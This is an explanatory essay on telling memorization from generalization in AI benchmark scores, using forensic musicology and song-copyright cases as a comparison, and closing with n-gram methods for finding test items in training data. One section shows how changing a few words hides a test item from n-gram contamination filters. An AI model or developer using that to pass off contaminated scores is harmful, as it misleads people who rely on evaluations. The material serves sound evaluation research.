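# Telling memorization from generalization when grading AI models, with forensic musicology as a comparison

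## What a test score is meant to show, and how seen questions spoil it

Researchers compare AI models using *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Each question and its reference answer form a *test item*. MMLU, one of the best-known benchmarks, has 14,042 multiple-choice questions at college level. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt remarks that technology executives now cite their company's MMLU result to shareholders. But many test items are on the public web, where developers also get much of their training text. A model with a high score may have the ability that the test measures, or its training data may have contained the questions, or both. An evaluator has to work out which, often without seeing the training data. Courts put a similar problem to forensic musicologists, who judge whether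 one songwriter copied another.

### Training a language model

A language model handles text as *tokens*, short strings that are often a whole common word or a piece of a rarer one. During *pretraining*, software feeds the model an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The software then slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that the token that actually comes next would get a higher probability next time.

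Training a model to predict trillions of tokens teaches it grammar, facts, some arithmetic, and some passages word for word. The training procedure doesn't distinguish between these kinds of learning. If the model gets better at predicting a web page that contains a maths problem and its solution, it may have improved at arithmetic or stored the page.

After pretraining, models are trained further. *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model whose training data anyone can search, went through a shorter "midtraining" stage and then post-training, which used example questions with good answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and tasks where the model earns a reward for good results. Test items can enter the training data at any of these stages. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) notes that training collections have grown by a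 factor of thousands since 2020. Unless filtering keeps pace, more test items will end up in them.

Machine learning developers used to train models on one part of the data and rank them on the rest. This split no longer works for models trained on web crawls because, as Hardt notes, evaluators neither know nor control what those models saw.

### From answers to a claim about unseen questions

One example is GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, divides it into a phenomenon (multi-step mathematical reasoning), a task (short answers to word problems) and a metric (the answer must match the reference exactly). The problems are a sample from a much larger set that the designers could have used, and readers take the score as a claim about that larger set.

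Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the step out. For a model $f$ and $n$ test items with questions $x_i$ and reference answers $y_i$, the benchmark yields the empirical error

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

where $\ell$ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so that accuracy is $1-\hat{R}(f)$. What people want to know is the expected error $R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)]$, the average over all the questions that might have come up. The first number is a fair estimate of the second under three conditions: the test items are independent of the model, they are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. Training on the test items breaks the independence between items and model. The score then remains a correct count of right answers on those items, but it no longer estimates performance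 on the others.

(Even a clean score can be overread, of course. Good results on grade-school word problems are not yet good results on "reasoning", and Bean and colleagues want that stretch defended separately.)

### Contamination, by the letter and by the substance

*Contamination* means that a model's training data contains test items or material equivalent to them. *Exposure* describes a single item, which is exposed if the training data contains that question or an equivalent.

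The easy case is an *exact duplicate*, a training text that contains the test item word for word, apart from formatting. A *semantic duplicate* has the same substance in different words. Spiesberger and colleagues give an example from MBPP, a benchmark of small programming tasks. One item asks for a function that flattens a nested list, turning a list that contains other lists into a single plain list. The reference solution keeps a stack of unfinished lists. In the training data of Olmo 3, they found a function that does the same job by calling itself on each inner list, with different variable names and a different description. A model that learns to write either function has learned what the test item asks for. Such duplicates can also help with other items in the same benchmark while doing little for related benchmarks, an effect the researchers call *shallow generalization*.

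*Excess Separability* (2026) also includes looser forms of contamination, in which a model has seen the document an item was drawn from, without the question and answer, or later discussion of the benchmark. These forms raise scores in different ways and by different amounts, so knowing only that a test is contaminated gives little idea of how much the scores are inflated.

### Memorization and generalization can go together

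*Memorization* here means answering by recalling seen material, so that success does not carry over to changed or new items. *Generalization* means succeeding on items the model has not seen, through an ability that carries over to them. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) draws a similar distinction between memorizing the exact sentence "Paris is the capital of France" and having knowledge of the fact, which means being able to use it in any wording.

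The same training produces both memorization and generalization. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models trained on a more predictable and a less predictable language at the point of optimal learning. By two of its measures of memorization, the models had memorized nearly all the training strings of the less predictable language and a sizable part of the more predictable one. By a third measure, which used one fixed threshold, they had memorized none of the less predictable language and almost all of the more predictable one. How much a model has memorized therefore depends partly on the measure, but by the first two, some memorization accompanied optimal learning.

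A model can still answer from recall when a question is meant to test reasoning. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine models on well-known riddles and on altered versions where the familiar answer no longer applies. The models that could complete more of the original riddles almost word for word also solved more of them. That alone proves little, since a stronger model might be better at both. But general strength would have helped on the altered riddles too, and recall did not. For each standard deviation of extra recall of the original, the odds of a right answer rose by 43% on the original riddle and fell by 24% on the altered one.

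Practice on similar problems is an intermediate case. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) imagine one model trained on three problems in the style of GSM8K and another trained on ten thousand. The first model may still have to reason to solve a fourth problem, while the second may need only a familiar pattern to solve its next one, even though it has never seen that problem.

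### When recall is the ability

For some tests, answering from memory is not a defect. One MMLU item asks for the name of the fallacy of arguing that a lack of evidence proves something. The answer is "appeal to ignorance", and Nwadike and colleagues observe that even a person could hardly derive it without having met the term. A model that recalls the name therefore shows the knowledge the question is meant to test.

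A knowledge test can allow a model to have seen the facts in training, but not the questions. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes FACTS Parametric, a test of factual knowledge from Google. It includes a question only if Wikipedia states the answer, because the researchers assume that Wikipedia is in every developer's training data. Yet they keep half of the 2,104 questions private. These decisions are consistent because the questions are a sample, used to estimate how much of a large body of facts a model can produce on request. Training on Wikipedia raises that share, whereas training on the 2,104 questions raises the score without improving the model's knowledge of the remaining facts.

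A model can also store a fact and still fail to answer a question about it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) profiled 13 models and found that the strongest had stored over 95% of the tested facts from Wikipedia, and that their errors came mostly from failing to recall stored facts.

### Three questions that people run together

Finding a test item in a model's training data establishes exposure, but not that the model retained the item (retention) or that this raised its score (inflation). *Score inflation* is the part of a benchmark score that is due to exposure, and neither exposure nor retention is enough to establish it.

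The first is a question about data, which developers mostly hold. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) looked at 30 models and found that the developers of only 9 had published enough for outsiders to judge the overlap.

Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, separated retention from inflation in an experiment with BERT, an early language model that learns by filling in hidden words. They mixed half of a test set, answers included, into BERT's pretraining text and kept the other half out, then trained the model for the task as usual. They measured retention as how much more often the pretrained model filled in the right answer on seen items than on unseen ones, and inflation as the gap in final test accuracy between the two groups. Because they split the items at random, that gap is due to exposure.

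With 100 copies of a film-review test among 600 million tokens of Wikipedia, retention was 15% and inflation was under 1%, so a model can retain test items with almost no effect on its score. With 200 copies among 60 million tokens, retention reached 60% and inflation almost 40%. When the test items came in the first third of pretraining, inflation rose as high as 17%, above the measured retention, so a model can fail a recall test and still score higher because it saw the items.

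These were small models of a kind that few people now use, and Magar and Schwartz doubted that every result would hold at larger scale. Still, the difference between remembering test items and scoring higher because of them matters in practice. The *Olmo 3* team focused on removing test items from midtraining data, on the grounds that models memorize most near the end of training. In the BERT experiments, the models remembered items seen last fairly well, but those items did not inflate scores under the usual schedule, in which each update gets smaller as training goes on. If that pattern holds for larger models, which is far from certain, cleaning only the late stages would miss the exposure that raises scores most.

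Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) report a stranger result in *Large Language Models Could Be Rote Learners*. They counted an MMLU item as memorized if a model, given the question, could reproduce the answer options exactly. Three small open models could do this for about 7% of the items or slightly fewer, and their accuracy on those items was 47.2% lower than on the rest. Xu and colleagues conclude that models get worse at solving problems the more they memorize. This goes further than their evidence, because they compared different items with each other, whereas Magar and Schwartz randomly chose which items the model saw. The memorized items seem to be mostly easy, so difficulty is an unlikely explanation, but they may differ from the rest in subject or format. A model that can reproduce four options also may not have memorized which one is right. The result shows only that a model can memorize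 a question's text and still answer it incorrectly.

### One item, four models

A test might ask, *A baker fills 6 trays with 14 rolls each and sells 29 rolls. How many are left?* The reference answer is 55. Four hypothetical models each get this question and a second version with 7 trays, where the right answer is 69.

| Imagined model | Item in training data? | What produces the answer | Answer, 6 trays | Score | Answer, 7 trays |
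|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexposed and able | No | Multiplies, then subtracts | 55 | 1 | 69 |
| Exposed and able | Yes | Multiplies, then subtracts | 55 | 1 | 69 |
| Exposed and reciting | Yes | Recalls "55" with the text | 55 | 1 | 55 |
| Unexposed and unable | No | Adds the three numbers | 49 | 0 | 50 |

The benchmark scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0. They identify the model that cannot do the sum, but the evaluator needs other evidence to tell the other three apart. A search of the training data would separate the able model that had not seen the question from the two models that had, but it would leave the able model that had seen it and the reciting model equally suspect. The seven-tray version identifies the reciting model but cannot show which of the two able models had seen the original.

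Inflation depends on what the model would have answered without the exposure. The exposed and able model would still have answered 55, so its inflation is zero, and an evaluator who removes every item found in the training data takes away a point the model would have earned anyway. The reciting model would not have earned the point without exposure, so all of it is inflation. The table leaves out a harder case, in which a model learned to multiply and subtract partly from this item. Exposure did raise that model's score, but by teaching it something, so the evaluator needs to know how well that learning carries over to other problems.

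A real model can solve some items and recites others from memory. For example, a model that can solve 60% of a 1,000-item benchmark unaided might have seen 300 of the items in training, a typical mix of easy and hard. If it recites all 300 correctly and solves 420 of the other 700, it scores 72%. The score is inflated by 12 points, rather than by the full 30% of items that were exposed, because the model would have solved 180 of those 300 anyway. A longer test would reduce random error but not this inflation. Chance in which items are picked moves a 60% score on 1,000 items by about 1.5 points in either direction. Ten times as many items would cut that to 0.5, but the inflation would still be 12 points if the same share of items were exposed.

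### Why compare this with music

A forensic musicologist also starts from a finished product, because nobody watched the composer at work. The expert has two songs and perhaps some evidence that the composer had a chance to hear the earlier one, which copyright lawyers call *access* and which corresponds to exposure. A songwriter who knew the earlier song may still have written the later one independently, just as a model that has seen a question may still work out the answer itself if it is able to. Two songs may also resemble each other because both use common phrases. The comparison is useful to an evaluator because musicologists have had to argue in court, against opposing experts, about how similar two songs must be before copying is the better explanation. Musicologists can compare both works directly, whereas evaluators often can't see the training data. However, an evaluator can give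 the model a seven-tray version of the question as many times as needed, while a court can't have a composer write the song again without having heard the earlier one.

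## How expert witnesses infer that a song was copied, and why they are disputed

A forensic musicologist usually begins by writing out both songs in musical notation to compare them note by note. The expert then studies their tempo, harmony, arrangement, duration, number of measures, structure and key, according to *More Than Meets the Ear* (Saadi, 2021), an article for entertainment lawyers.

Two songs are often in different keys, so the expert moves them to a common key or replaces the names of notes and chords with their positions in the scale. The disputed chords in Marvin Gaye's "Let's Get It On" are E-flat, G minor, A-flat and B-flat seventh. In the key of E-flat, they are built on the first, third, fourth and fifth notes of the scale, so musicians write them I–iii–IV–V. Ed Sheeran's "Thinking Out Loud" has I–I–IV–V, which matches in three places out of four. Experts may also adjust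 note lengths. In the suit over Led Zeppelin's "Stairway to Heaven", the band's expert halved every note length in the earlier song so that the two would line up on the page.

The expert then compares melody, harmony, rhythm and form (the order of sections and repeats). Form can matter a good deal. *Forensic Musicology* (Begault, Heise and Peltier, 2014) describes the 1976 case in which a court decided that George Harrison had unknowingly copied the Chiffons' "He's So Fine" in "My Sweet Lord". Both songs use two short motifs, neither very original. But Harrison repeated each motif about as many times as the earlier song does, and an early recording of his song had the same small ornamental note.

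Finally, the expert searches for *prior art*, earlier works that contain the same elements. The expert sets aside as commonplace any element that appears in many earlier songs and bases the opinion on the rest.

### What a court has to decide

US courts ask whether the defendant copied and, if so, whether the copying was unlawful. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, set out both questions in *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020). A songwriter who independently comes up with an existing tune does not infringe, so the plaintiff must prove copying in fact. Copying rarely has witnesses, so plaintiffs usually prove it indirectly, by showing that the defendant had access to the earlier song and that the two songs share *probative similarity*, a likeness that suggests copying rather than coincidence, independent creation or a common source.

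Any shared feature can serve as evidence of copying, even one that copyright doesn't protect. In *Pivot Point v. Charlene Products*, a dispute over mannequin heads, the earlier head had two hairlines because its makers had put the first one in the wrong place. Nobody would claim a copyright in that mistake, but the later head also had two hairlines, which is hard to explain without copying.

Whether the copying was unlawful depends on how much protected expression the defendant took. Copyright does not cover scales, arpeggios (chords played one note at a time) or other common building blocks. The Ninth Circuit has the jury compare the remaining material twice, once by objective criteria with the help of experts and once as ordinary listeners without them. Judges have used "substantial similarity" for both copying and unlawful taking, which has caused decades of confusion. The University of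 Birmingham's *More than Just a Tune* recommends first asking whether the similarity points to copying and, only if it does, whether it is substantial.

A plaintiff who can't show access may still argue that the songs are *strikingly* similar, meaning that only copying could explain the likeness.

### Counting notes in *Selle v. Gibb*

Ronald Selle, an Illinois antique dealer with a degree in music education, wrote "Let It End" in 1975 and sent it to fourteen publishers. Eleven returned it and three never answered. In 1978 he heard the Bee Gees' "How Deep Is Your Love" on a neighbour's cassette player and took it for his own song. Selle could not connect the band with any of the publishers, so his case depended on Arrand Parsons, a music theorist from Northwestern University.

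Reynolds's *Selle v. Gibb and the Forensic Analysis of Plagiarism* describes the 1983 trial. Parsons, Selle's expert witness, gave the jurors printed cards with transparent overlays, on which numbered red arrows joined the matching notes. The first eight measures had 34 notes in Selle's song and 40 in the Bee Gees' song, and 24 notes matched in pitch at or near the same point in the rhythm. Another 14 matched in the closing theme. Parsons testified that the two songs could not have been written independently, and that he knew of no other pair by different composers with so many striking similarities.

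On cross-examination, Parsons said that he had never compared two popular songs before. The Bee Gees' lawyer named eighteen of the band's albums, and Parsons had not listened to any of them. He also did not know whether popular songs tend to resemble each other closely, so he could count 24 matches but could not tell whether 24 was a lot. When the lawyer asked whether the band must have copied one of the themes from Selle, Parsons said that he would not know.

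The jury found for Selle anyway. It may have helped that Maurice Gibb identified an excerpt of "Let It End" as his own song when it was played in court. The judge set the verdict aside, and the appeals court agreed. Selle had offered only speculation that the Bee Gees could have heard his song, and Parsons had not ruled out a common source. The appeals court also limited what a jury can infer from striking similarity. If a composer admitted to keeping a song under lock and key, a jury could not infer from any similarity, however close, that someone else had heard it.

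Reynolds also objects to the count on musical grounds. It gives every note the same weight, although some notes carry a melody and others only fill it in, and it leaves out relationships between notes that are not adjacent. Reynolds thinks experts keep using such counts because jurors find them easy to follow and judges do not know that music theorists would reject them.

### Claims that a feature is rare

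In *Gaste v. Kaiserman*, the plaintiff's expert relied on both the number of matches and an unusual feature. The French composer Louis Gaste said that "Feelings", a 1973 hit by Morris Albert, copied a song he had written in 1956 for a film that few people saw. According to the expert, every measure of "Feelings" had a source somewhere in the older song. Both songs also had an "evaded resolution" in the same place, where the harmony leads a listener to expect one chord but moves to another. The expert had never seen another song move from a minor key to the related major key in this way, though the key change itself is common. The defence called its own musicologist. The jury found for Gaste, and the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the verdict in 1988.

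An expert's statement that "I have never seen this before" is better evidence of copying than a count of matching notes, because it bears on whether the match is unusual. But its value depends on how many songs the expert knows and would remember, which a jury can't check.

Walter Everett and John Covach each wrote an analysis that formed part of a complaint against Sheeran over "Thinking Out Loud". Everett tried to use a survey instead of relying on memory. He examined more than 6,000 songs from 1955 to 1975 and found only a handful with the features he considered most distinctive in Gaye's "Let's Get It On". By his account, only Gaye's song and Sheeran's combined them. He concluded that Sheeran had infringed knowingly and willfully. Covach thought it "almost impossible" that the similarities had arisen by chance.

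The survey is an improvement because another expert could repeat it. But it stops in 1975, and Sheeran and his co-writer Amy Wadge wrote their song in 2014. The survey cannot rule out that other songs used the combination in the four decades between, and Sheeran could have picked it up from one of them. The rarity of a match also does not establish how often such matches come from copying, and a count of songs cannot establish whether Sheeran acted knowingly.

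Heirs of Ed Townsend, who co-wrote Gaye's song, sued Sheeran, and in May 2023 a jury found that he had not infringed. An investment firm that owned a ninth of the song's royalties had sued separately, and the Second Circuit ended that case without a trial in *Structured Asset Sales, LLC v. Sheeran* (2024). By then the claim had narrowed to the chord progression combined with the timing of the chord changes, two of which come slightly ahead of the beat. Sheeran's expert, Lawrence Ferrara, had found the same combination in at least two earlier songs, "Georgy Girl" and "Since I Lost My Baby".

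Covach did not dispute the find but replied that the combination was missing from the best-known recordings of both songs. The Second Circuit considered this irrelevant because of a difference between two uses of prior art. A defendant may argue that both songwriters borrowed from a particular earlier song, which requires that both had the chance to hear it. Or the defendant may argue that the element is common property, and earlier uses support that argument even if neither songwriter knew of them.

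The same case shows how an expert's reconstruction can make two songs seem more alike. The 1909 copyright law, which governed Gaye's song, protects only the sheet music that the owner deposited with the Copyright Office. That sheet music had no bass part. Covach inferred one by taking the lowest note of each chord, and his bass line matched both Gaye's recording and Sheeran's song. He called it the most obvious choice but conceded that it was one of many possibilities, and the trial judge excluded it.

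### When the songwriter had heard the earlier song

In the trial over their 2013 hit "Blurred Lines", Robin Thicke and Pharrell Williams acknowledged that Marvin Gaye had inspired them and that they had had access to his "Got To Give It Up", so the dispute was about similarity. According to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Williams v. Gaye* (2018), the Gaye family's expert Judith Finell found a "constellation" of eight similarities, including the signature phrase, hooks, bass melodies and percussion choices. Ingrid Monson of Harvard, also for the Gayes, played the jury "mash-ups", recordings that laid one song over the other, to show that their melodies and harmonies fit together. Sandy Wilbur, the expert for Thicke and Williams, disputed all eight similarities and found no substantial likeness in melody, rhythm, harmony, structure or lyrics.

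The jury found infringement, and the final judgment came to about $5.3 million plus half of the song's future songwriting and publishing revenue. Two of the three appeal judges upheld the finding against Thicke and Williams, stressing that they had to defer to a jury after a full trial. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen dissented, arguing that the songs differed in melody, harmony and rhythm and that the majority had let the Gayes copyright a musical style.

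At the time, the Ninth Circuit still followed the *inverse ratio rule*, under which a plaintiff with stronger evidence of access had to show less similarity. The court had adopted the rule in 1977 while admitting that nobody could quantify it. Later rulings disagreed about how it worked. A 2000 ruling held that strong evidence of access lowered the similarity required but that weak evidence did not raise it, while a 2018 ruling also let strong similarity make up for weak evidence of access. In *Williams v. Gaye*, the majority first defended the rule as binding, then issued an amended opinion four months later that no longer mentioned it.

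The court abandoned the rule in 2020, in the "Stairway to Heaven" case. Michael Skidmore, a trustee for the estate of the guitarist Randy Wolfe, claimed that the song's opening copied Wolfe's instrumental "Taurus". Wolfe's band, Spirit, had played the same venue as Led Zeppelin at least three times between 1968 and 1970. Jimmy Page testified that he owned the album with "Taurus" on it but denied knowing the piece. The jury found that Page and the singer Robert Plant had access to "Taurus", but that the two songs were not substantially similar.

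The jurors had heard two musicologists compare the same few bars of the two pieces. Alexander Stewart, for the estate, said both have a descending chromatic line (one that moves by the smallest steps on a piano) that skips the note E and returns to A. He also pointed to matching note lengths, three shared pairs of notes, runs of eighth notes, and certain pitches that occur in the same proportions. Ferrara, the expert who later testified for Sheeran, compared the shared pairs to the "ab" in "crab" and "absent", and the shared pitches to the letters that "senator" and "treason" have in common. These analogies account for the pairs and proportions fairly well, but they do less to explain why both lines skip the E. Ferrara maintained, however, that all the similarities were either commonplace or random.

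Skidmore argued on appeal that the judge should have told the jury about the inverse ratio rule. The Ninth Circuit instead overruled its precedents adopting the rule. It held that copyright law contains no such rule. Taken to its limit, the rule would make a defendant who had complete access to a song liable even if the two songs bore no resemblance. The rule also favoured owners of famous works, which everyone has had a chance to hear. With streaming, a plaintiff could establish access just by showing that a work was available on demand.

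This objection is convincing against letting access decide how much a songwriter took, because proof that the songwriter heard a song does not make the two songs more alike. It is less convincing on whether any copying happened, because a modest similarity is probably a coincidence if the songwriter never heard the earlier song, and more suspicious if they owned the record. The court still allowed access as circumstantial evidence of copying. An evaluator who finds test items in the training data can make the same mistake as the old rule by accepting weak evidence that those items raised the score.

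In *Gray v. Hudson*, the plaintiffs again had good evidence of access, but the songs shared little that copyright protects. A group of Christian hip-hop artists, whose song had millions of views on YouTube, sued Katy Perry over "Dark Horse". Their expert, Todd Decker, compared a short repeating figure in each song and relied on the combination of shared features rather than any single one. A jury found infringement in 2019. The trial judge overturned the verdict, and the Ninth Circuit agreed in 2022 that the shared part of the figure was a conventional arrangement of musical building blocks.

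### The reggaeton litigation

The largest recent case is about the drum pattern in most reggaeton. The producers Steely & Clevie released "Fish Market" in 1989, and in 2021 Cleveland "Clevie" Browne and the heirs of Wycliffe "Steely" Johnson sued, claiming that the pattern was copied from it. Music Business Worldwide's *Bad Bunny wins crucial reggaeton ‘dembow’ rhythm ruling* reports that the claim covers nearly 2,000 tracks by more than 150 artists. Both sides argued from prior art. According to Law360's *Who Owns A Beat* (2025), the defendants said that the rhythm combines older common elements such as the Afro-Cuban habanera. The plaintiffs' lawyer, quoted in Complete Music Update (2026), replied that nobody had found the rhythm's seven elements together in any work before "Fish Market".

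On July 1, 2026, Judge André Birotte Jr. left the question to a jury. The experts gave credible but conflicting accounts of which elements the works contained, how they functioned and whether they were commonplace. Loeb & Loeb's *Browne v. Donalds* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that he refused most requests to exclude experts because their disagreements affected how much weight a jury should give their testimony, not whether it should hear it. He allowed Browne and a mixing engineer to describe how they had made "Fish Market", but found that this experience did not qualify them to give an expert opinion that nobody had made anything like it before.

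Two months later, on September 1, Birotte reversed himself on the main point, ruling that the plaintiffs had not shown that the full combination appeared in any single work they owned. Even if its elements were spread across several works, the plaintiffs could not combine them into a new one and sue over that. He did not decide whether the rhythm is original, and claims over the copying of sound recordings continue. In *Baby step in the right direction for the Reggaeton Case*, the forensic musicologist McBrearty (2026) welcomes the ruling but notes that it does not declare the beat free for anyone to use. The ruling came a little over a year after the Supreme Court refused, in June 2025, to revive the second Sheeran suit.

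Five years into the case, the experts had filed full analyses of a pattern that the plaintiffs had not tied to a specific work. Each side's comparison was limited by how well it identified what it was comparing.

### The objections, and what musicologists reply

Forensic musicology is disputed partly because two qualified experts can study the same bars and swear to opposite conclusions. Begault and colleagues, who work in the field, concede that it has no stated method for reaching an objective result. Experts also rarely learn whether they were right, because in most song disputes nobody independently establishes whether the songwriter copied. A chemist, by contrast, can test a procedure on samples of known composition. Each case has its own circumstances, so experts can't repeat it as they would an experiment.

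Experts have no agreed method, so they make many small choices, each of which can favour the side paying them. A transcription of a pop song has to leave out some of what the singer does, and a selective one can make two melodies look more alike than they sound. Where the expert divides a melody into phrases can also affect the comparison. In *Johnson v. Gordon*, an expert turned one melody upside down and backwards, altered its rhythm and added a note, and some of the notes still did not match. Mash-ups like Monson's are suspect because their makers often have to shift pitch or tempo to make the songs fit. In a suit against Britney Spears, the defence answered the plaintiffs' mash-up by making similar ones with other music.

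Aregood, in *Blurring the Line*, worries that jurors do not notice when an expert moves from measurement to personal interpretation. Some judges do notice. In a case described in Expert Witness Profiler's *Relying on personal intuition is not a valid methodology*, the court excluded a witness who claimed a "unique perception" but had made no transcriptions and had not searched for prior art.

Begault and colleagues, who work in the profession, propose a stricter procedure. The expert should write down the points of comparison, and what counts as a match on each, before starting the analysis. The report should include every result, even those that hurt the client, and the limits of the method, with enough detail for another expert to repeat the work. Experts should not speculate about what a songwriter absorbed unconsciously or substitute their own impressions for a lay listener's.

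Reynolds wants more musical analysis. An expert should study each song separately, working out its themes, its form and which notes matter most, before comparing the two. That way, the phrases of one song don't determine how the expert divides the other into phrases. Several kinds of analysis should also point to the same conclusion.

These proposals would make it easier to see where two experts disagree, and harder for an expert to pick only the comparisons that suit a client. They would not show how often experts are wrong. Begault and colleagues admit that error rates may not be known for a long time. Until someone measures them, an expert can follow a careful procedure and still have no basis for saying how likely it is that a song was copied.

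In *The Evidentiary Use and Misuse of Forensic Musicology in Copyright Litigation* (2024), Yen, a law professor at Boston College, accepts that musicologists can point out formal similarities and help jurors understand whether these suggest copying. But Yen argues that courts should stop admitting musicologists' opinions on whether the defendant copied, because those opinions are not reliable enough to meet the federal rules on expert evidence.

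Yen's proposal would cause trouble for the doctrine of striking similarity. Selle lost partly because Parsons would not testify that only copying could explain the likeness, and Yen would exclude that kind of opinion. Under the proposal, a plaintiff without evidence of access could still show the jury how unusual a likeness is, but no expert could testify that it must have come from copying. That restriction seems fair, given how little Parsons, or Everett with his 6,000 songs, had to support such a conclusion. It might also change fewer verdicts than one would expect, since opposing musicologists had little or no effect on jurors in the simulated trial of *Do Experts Matter?* (2022).

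### What carries over to AI models

Several of these ideas have a counterpart in the evaluation of models.

| In a song dispute | In testing a model | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access: the songwriter had a chance to hear the earlier song | Exposure: the model met the test item in training | Copying or recall was possible | Whether it happened |
| Prior art: earlier songs contain the same element | Ordinary text: many documents contain the same wording | The match may have another source | Whether this songwriter or model used that source |
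| Striking similarity: only copying would explain the likeness | Verbatim recall: the model reproduces long, unusual wording from the item | The earlier song or text was the source | Whether the copying was unlawful, or whether recall raised the score |

The comparison in the first row is only approximate. Page owned the album but may never have played "Taurus", whereas a document in the final training data did go through the training software. Anyone who holds the data can search it for the test item, which is impossible with a songwriter's memory. A developer can also train a second model without the item and compare the two models, much as Magar and Schwartz compared seen and unseen items in BERT.

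A match can count as striking similarity only if the material could have taken many forms, as a forty-note melody or the full text of a long exam question could. The answer "55" doesn't qualify. Every model that does the sum correctly will give it, so a match with the reference answer is no evidence of recall. A wrong answer can be better evidence. If the reference answer contains an error and the model repeats it, that suggests recall, much as the second hairline suggested that the mannequin had been copied.

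The reggaeton ruling does not apply to grading AI models. Under that ruling, a copyright owner can't combine parts of several works into one claim, but a model's score on a test item may still rise when it has learned parts of that item from many different documents.

Copyright law also has a different purpose from model grading. It protects expression, so a songwriter who copied only a common chord progression wins the case. But a model that recites the answer to a puzzle has not shown that it can solve puzzles, even if the puzzle is very common. A court left in doubt must find for the defendant, because the plaintiff has the burden of proof. An evaluator has no such default, so failing to prove contamination doesn't show that the score is clean.

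## Searching the training data for word sequences from the test

Searching the training data for a whole test item finds only exact copies, but web pages often reproduce a question imperfectly, for example by leaving out the answer options or introducing a typo. Evaluators therefore search for pieces of the item. An *n-gram* is a run of n consecutive units, usually words or tokens. The standard method, n-gram overlap, measures how many of an item's n-grams also occur in the training data.

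### How the search works

The evaluator usually begins by *normalizing* both texts, which means converting them to lower case and removing punctuation, so that "Trays," and "trays" count as the same word. But normalizing also turns "3.5" into "35" and can make two different lines of code identical.

A program then slides a window n tokens wide along the text, one token at a time, and records the n-gram at each position. With n = 4, "a baker fills 6 trays" gives "a baker fills 6" and "baker fills 6 trays". A text of L tokens has L − n + 1 n-grams, and consecutive n-grams share n − 1 tokens.

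A training set of a trillion tokens has nearly a trillion n-grams, too many to compare one by one with those of a benchmark. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, turned each n-gram into a single number, a *hash*, using a method that Richard Karp and Michael Rabin published in 1987. If $t_i$ is the number that stands for the i-th token, and b and q are fixed constants, the hash of the n-gram that starts there is

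$$H_i = (t_i b^{n-1} + t_{i+1} b^{n-2} + \dots + t_{i+n-1}) \bmod q.$$

When the window moves on by one token, the program doesn't have to start again. It removes the token that has left and adds the one that has entered:

$$H_{i+1} = (b\,(H_i - t_i b^{n-1}) + t_{i+n}) \bmod q.$$

Identical n-grams always get the same hash, so a program can look up a test item by checking which of its hashes also occur among those of the training data. According to *Unveiling the Spectrum of Data Contamination in Language Models* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), the developers of Meta's Llama 2 instead used a suffix array, a list of every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. The sorting lets a program find any phrase the way a reader finds a word in a dictionary.

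The evaluator still needs a rule for which items to flag. The strictest rule flags an item on any match. Other rules give each item a score between 0 and 1 and flag it above some threshold. The score may be the share of the item's tokens that lie inside a match, the share of its n-grams that match, or the length of the longest match as a share of the item. These scores can differ a good deal. The table compares them for a 40-token question that shares 16 tokens with the training data, either in one run or in two separate runs of eight, with n set to 8.

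| Score | One run of 16 tokens | Two runs of 8 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 40% | 40% |
| Share of 8-grams | 27% (9 of 33) | 6% (2 of 33) |
| Longest match | 40% | 20% |

A single run of 16 matching tokens is better evidence that somebody copied the question than two shorter runs with the same total, because the shorter runs can come from two unrelated documents. The share of matching tokens is the same in both cases. Parsons's count of 24 matching notes in *Selle v. Gibb* was also a total that didn't distinguish one long run from several short ones.

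### A forty-token question with a few words changed

The 40-token question has 28 13-grams. If a web page reproduces it with one word changed at position 20, the 13 that include that position no longer match. The other 15 still match, so any rule that needs only one match will flag the item.

Changing three tokens is enough to hide a 40-token question from a search for matching 13-grams. If the changes are at positions 13, 26 and 39, the longest unchanged run is 12 tokens, so all 28 of its 13-grams are altered. In general, ⌊L/n⌋ well-placed changes (L divided by n, rounded down) alter every n-gram in a question of L tokens. The same 40-token question would need five changes if n were 8, but only two if n were 20. A person would recognize the altered question at once, and a model can learn the answer from it just as well if the changes leave the answer the same.

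### The rules that developers used from 2020 to 2023

Later developers followed the approach OpenAI took with GPT-3 in 2020. As Deng and colleagues describe it, OpenAI filtered the training data by searching for 13-grams (sequences of 13 words) shared with the benchmarks. To measure the remaining overlap, it chose a sequence length for each benchmark so that only 5% of the items were shorter, with a maximum of 13 words and, for natural text, a minimum of 8. It flagged any item with at least one match.

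For PaLM (2022), Google flagged a test item if more than 70% of its 8-grams occurred in the training data. For GPT-4 (2023), OpenAI took three random 50-character strings from each item and searched for those. For Llama 2 (2023), Meta measured the share of an item's tokens that lay in matches of more than 10 tokens, allowing up to four mismatched tokens in each match. It called an item clean if the share was below 20% and dirty if it was above 80%.

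The next table shows how these rules apply to the two altered copies, assuming that each word is one token of five characters and that each changed word is replaced by another of the same length.

| Rule | One word changed | Three words changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3: any shared 13-gram | Flagged (15 of 28 survive) | Missed (none survives) |
| PaLM: over 70% of 8-grams | Flagged (25 of 33, or 76%) | Missed (15 of 33, or 45%) |
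| GPT-4: any of three random 50-character strings | Flagged with 95% probability | Flagged with 52% probability |
| Llama 2: share of tokens in long matches | Dirty (at least 97%) | Dirty (at least 90%) |

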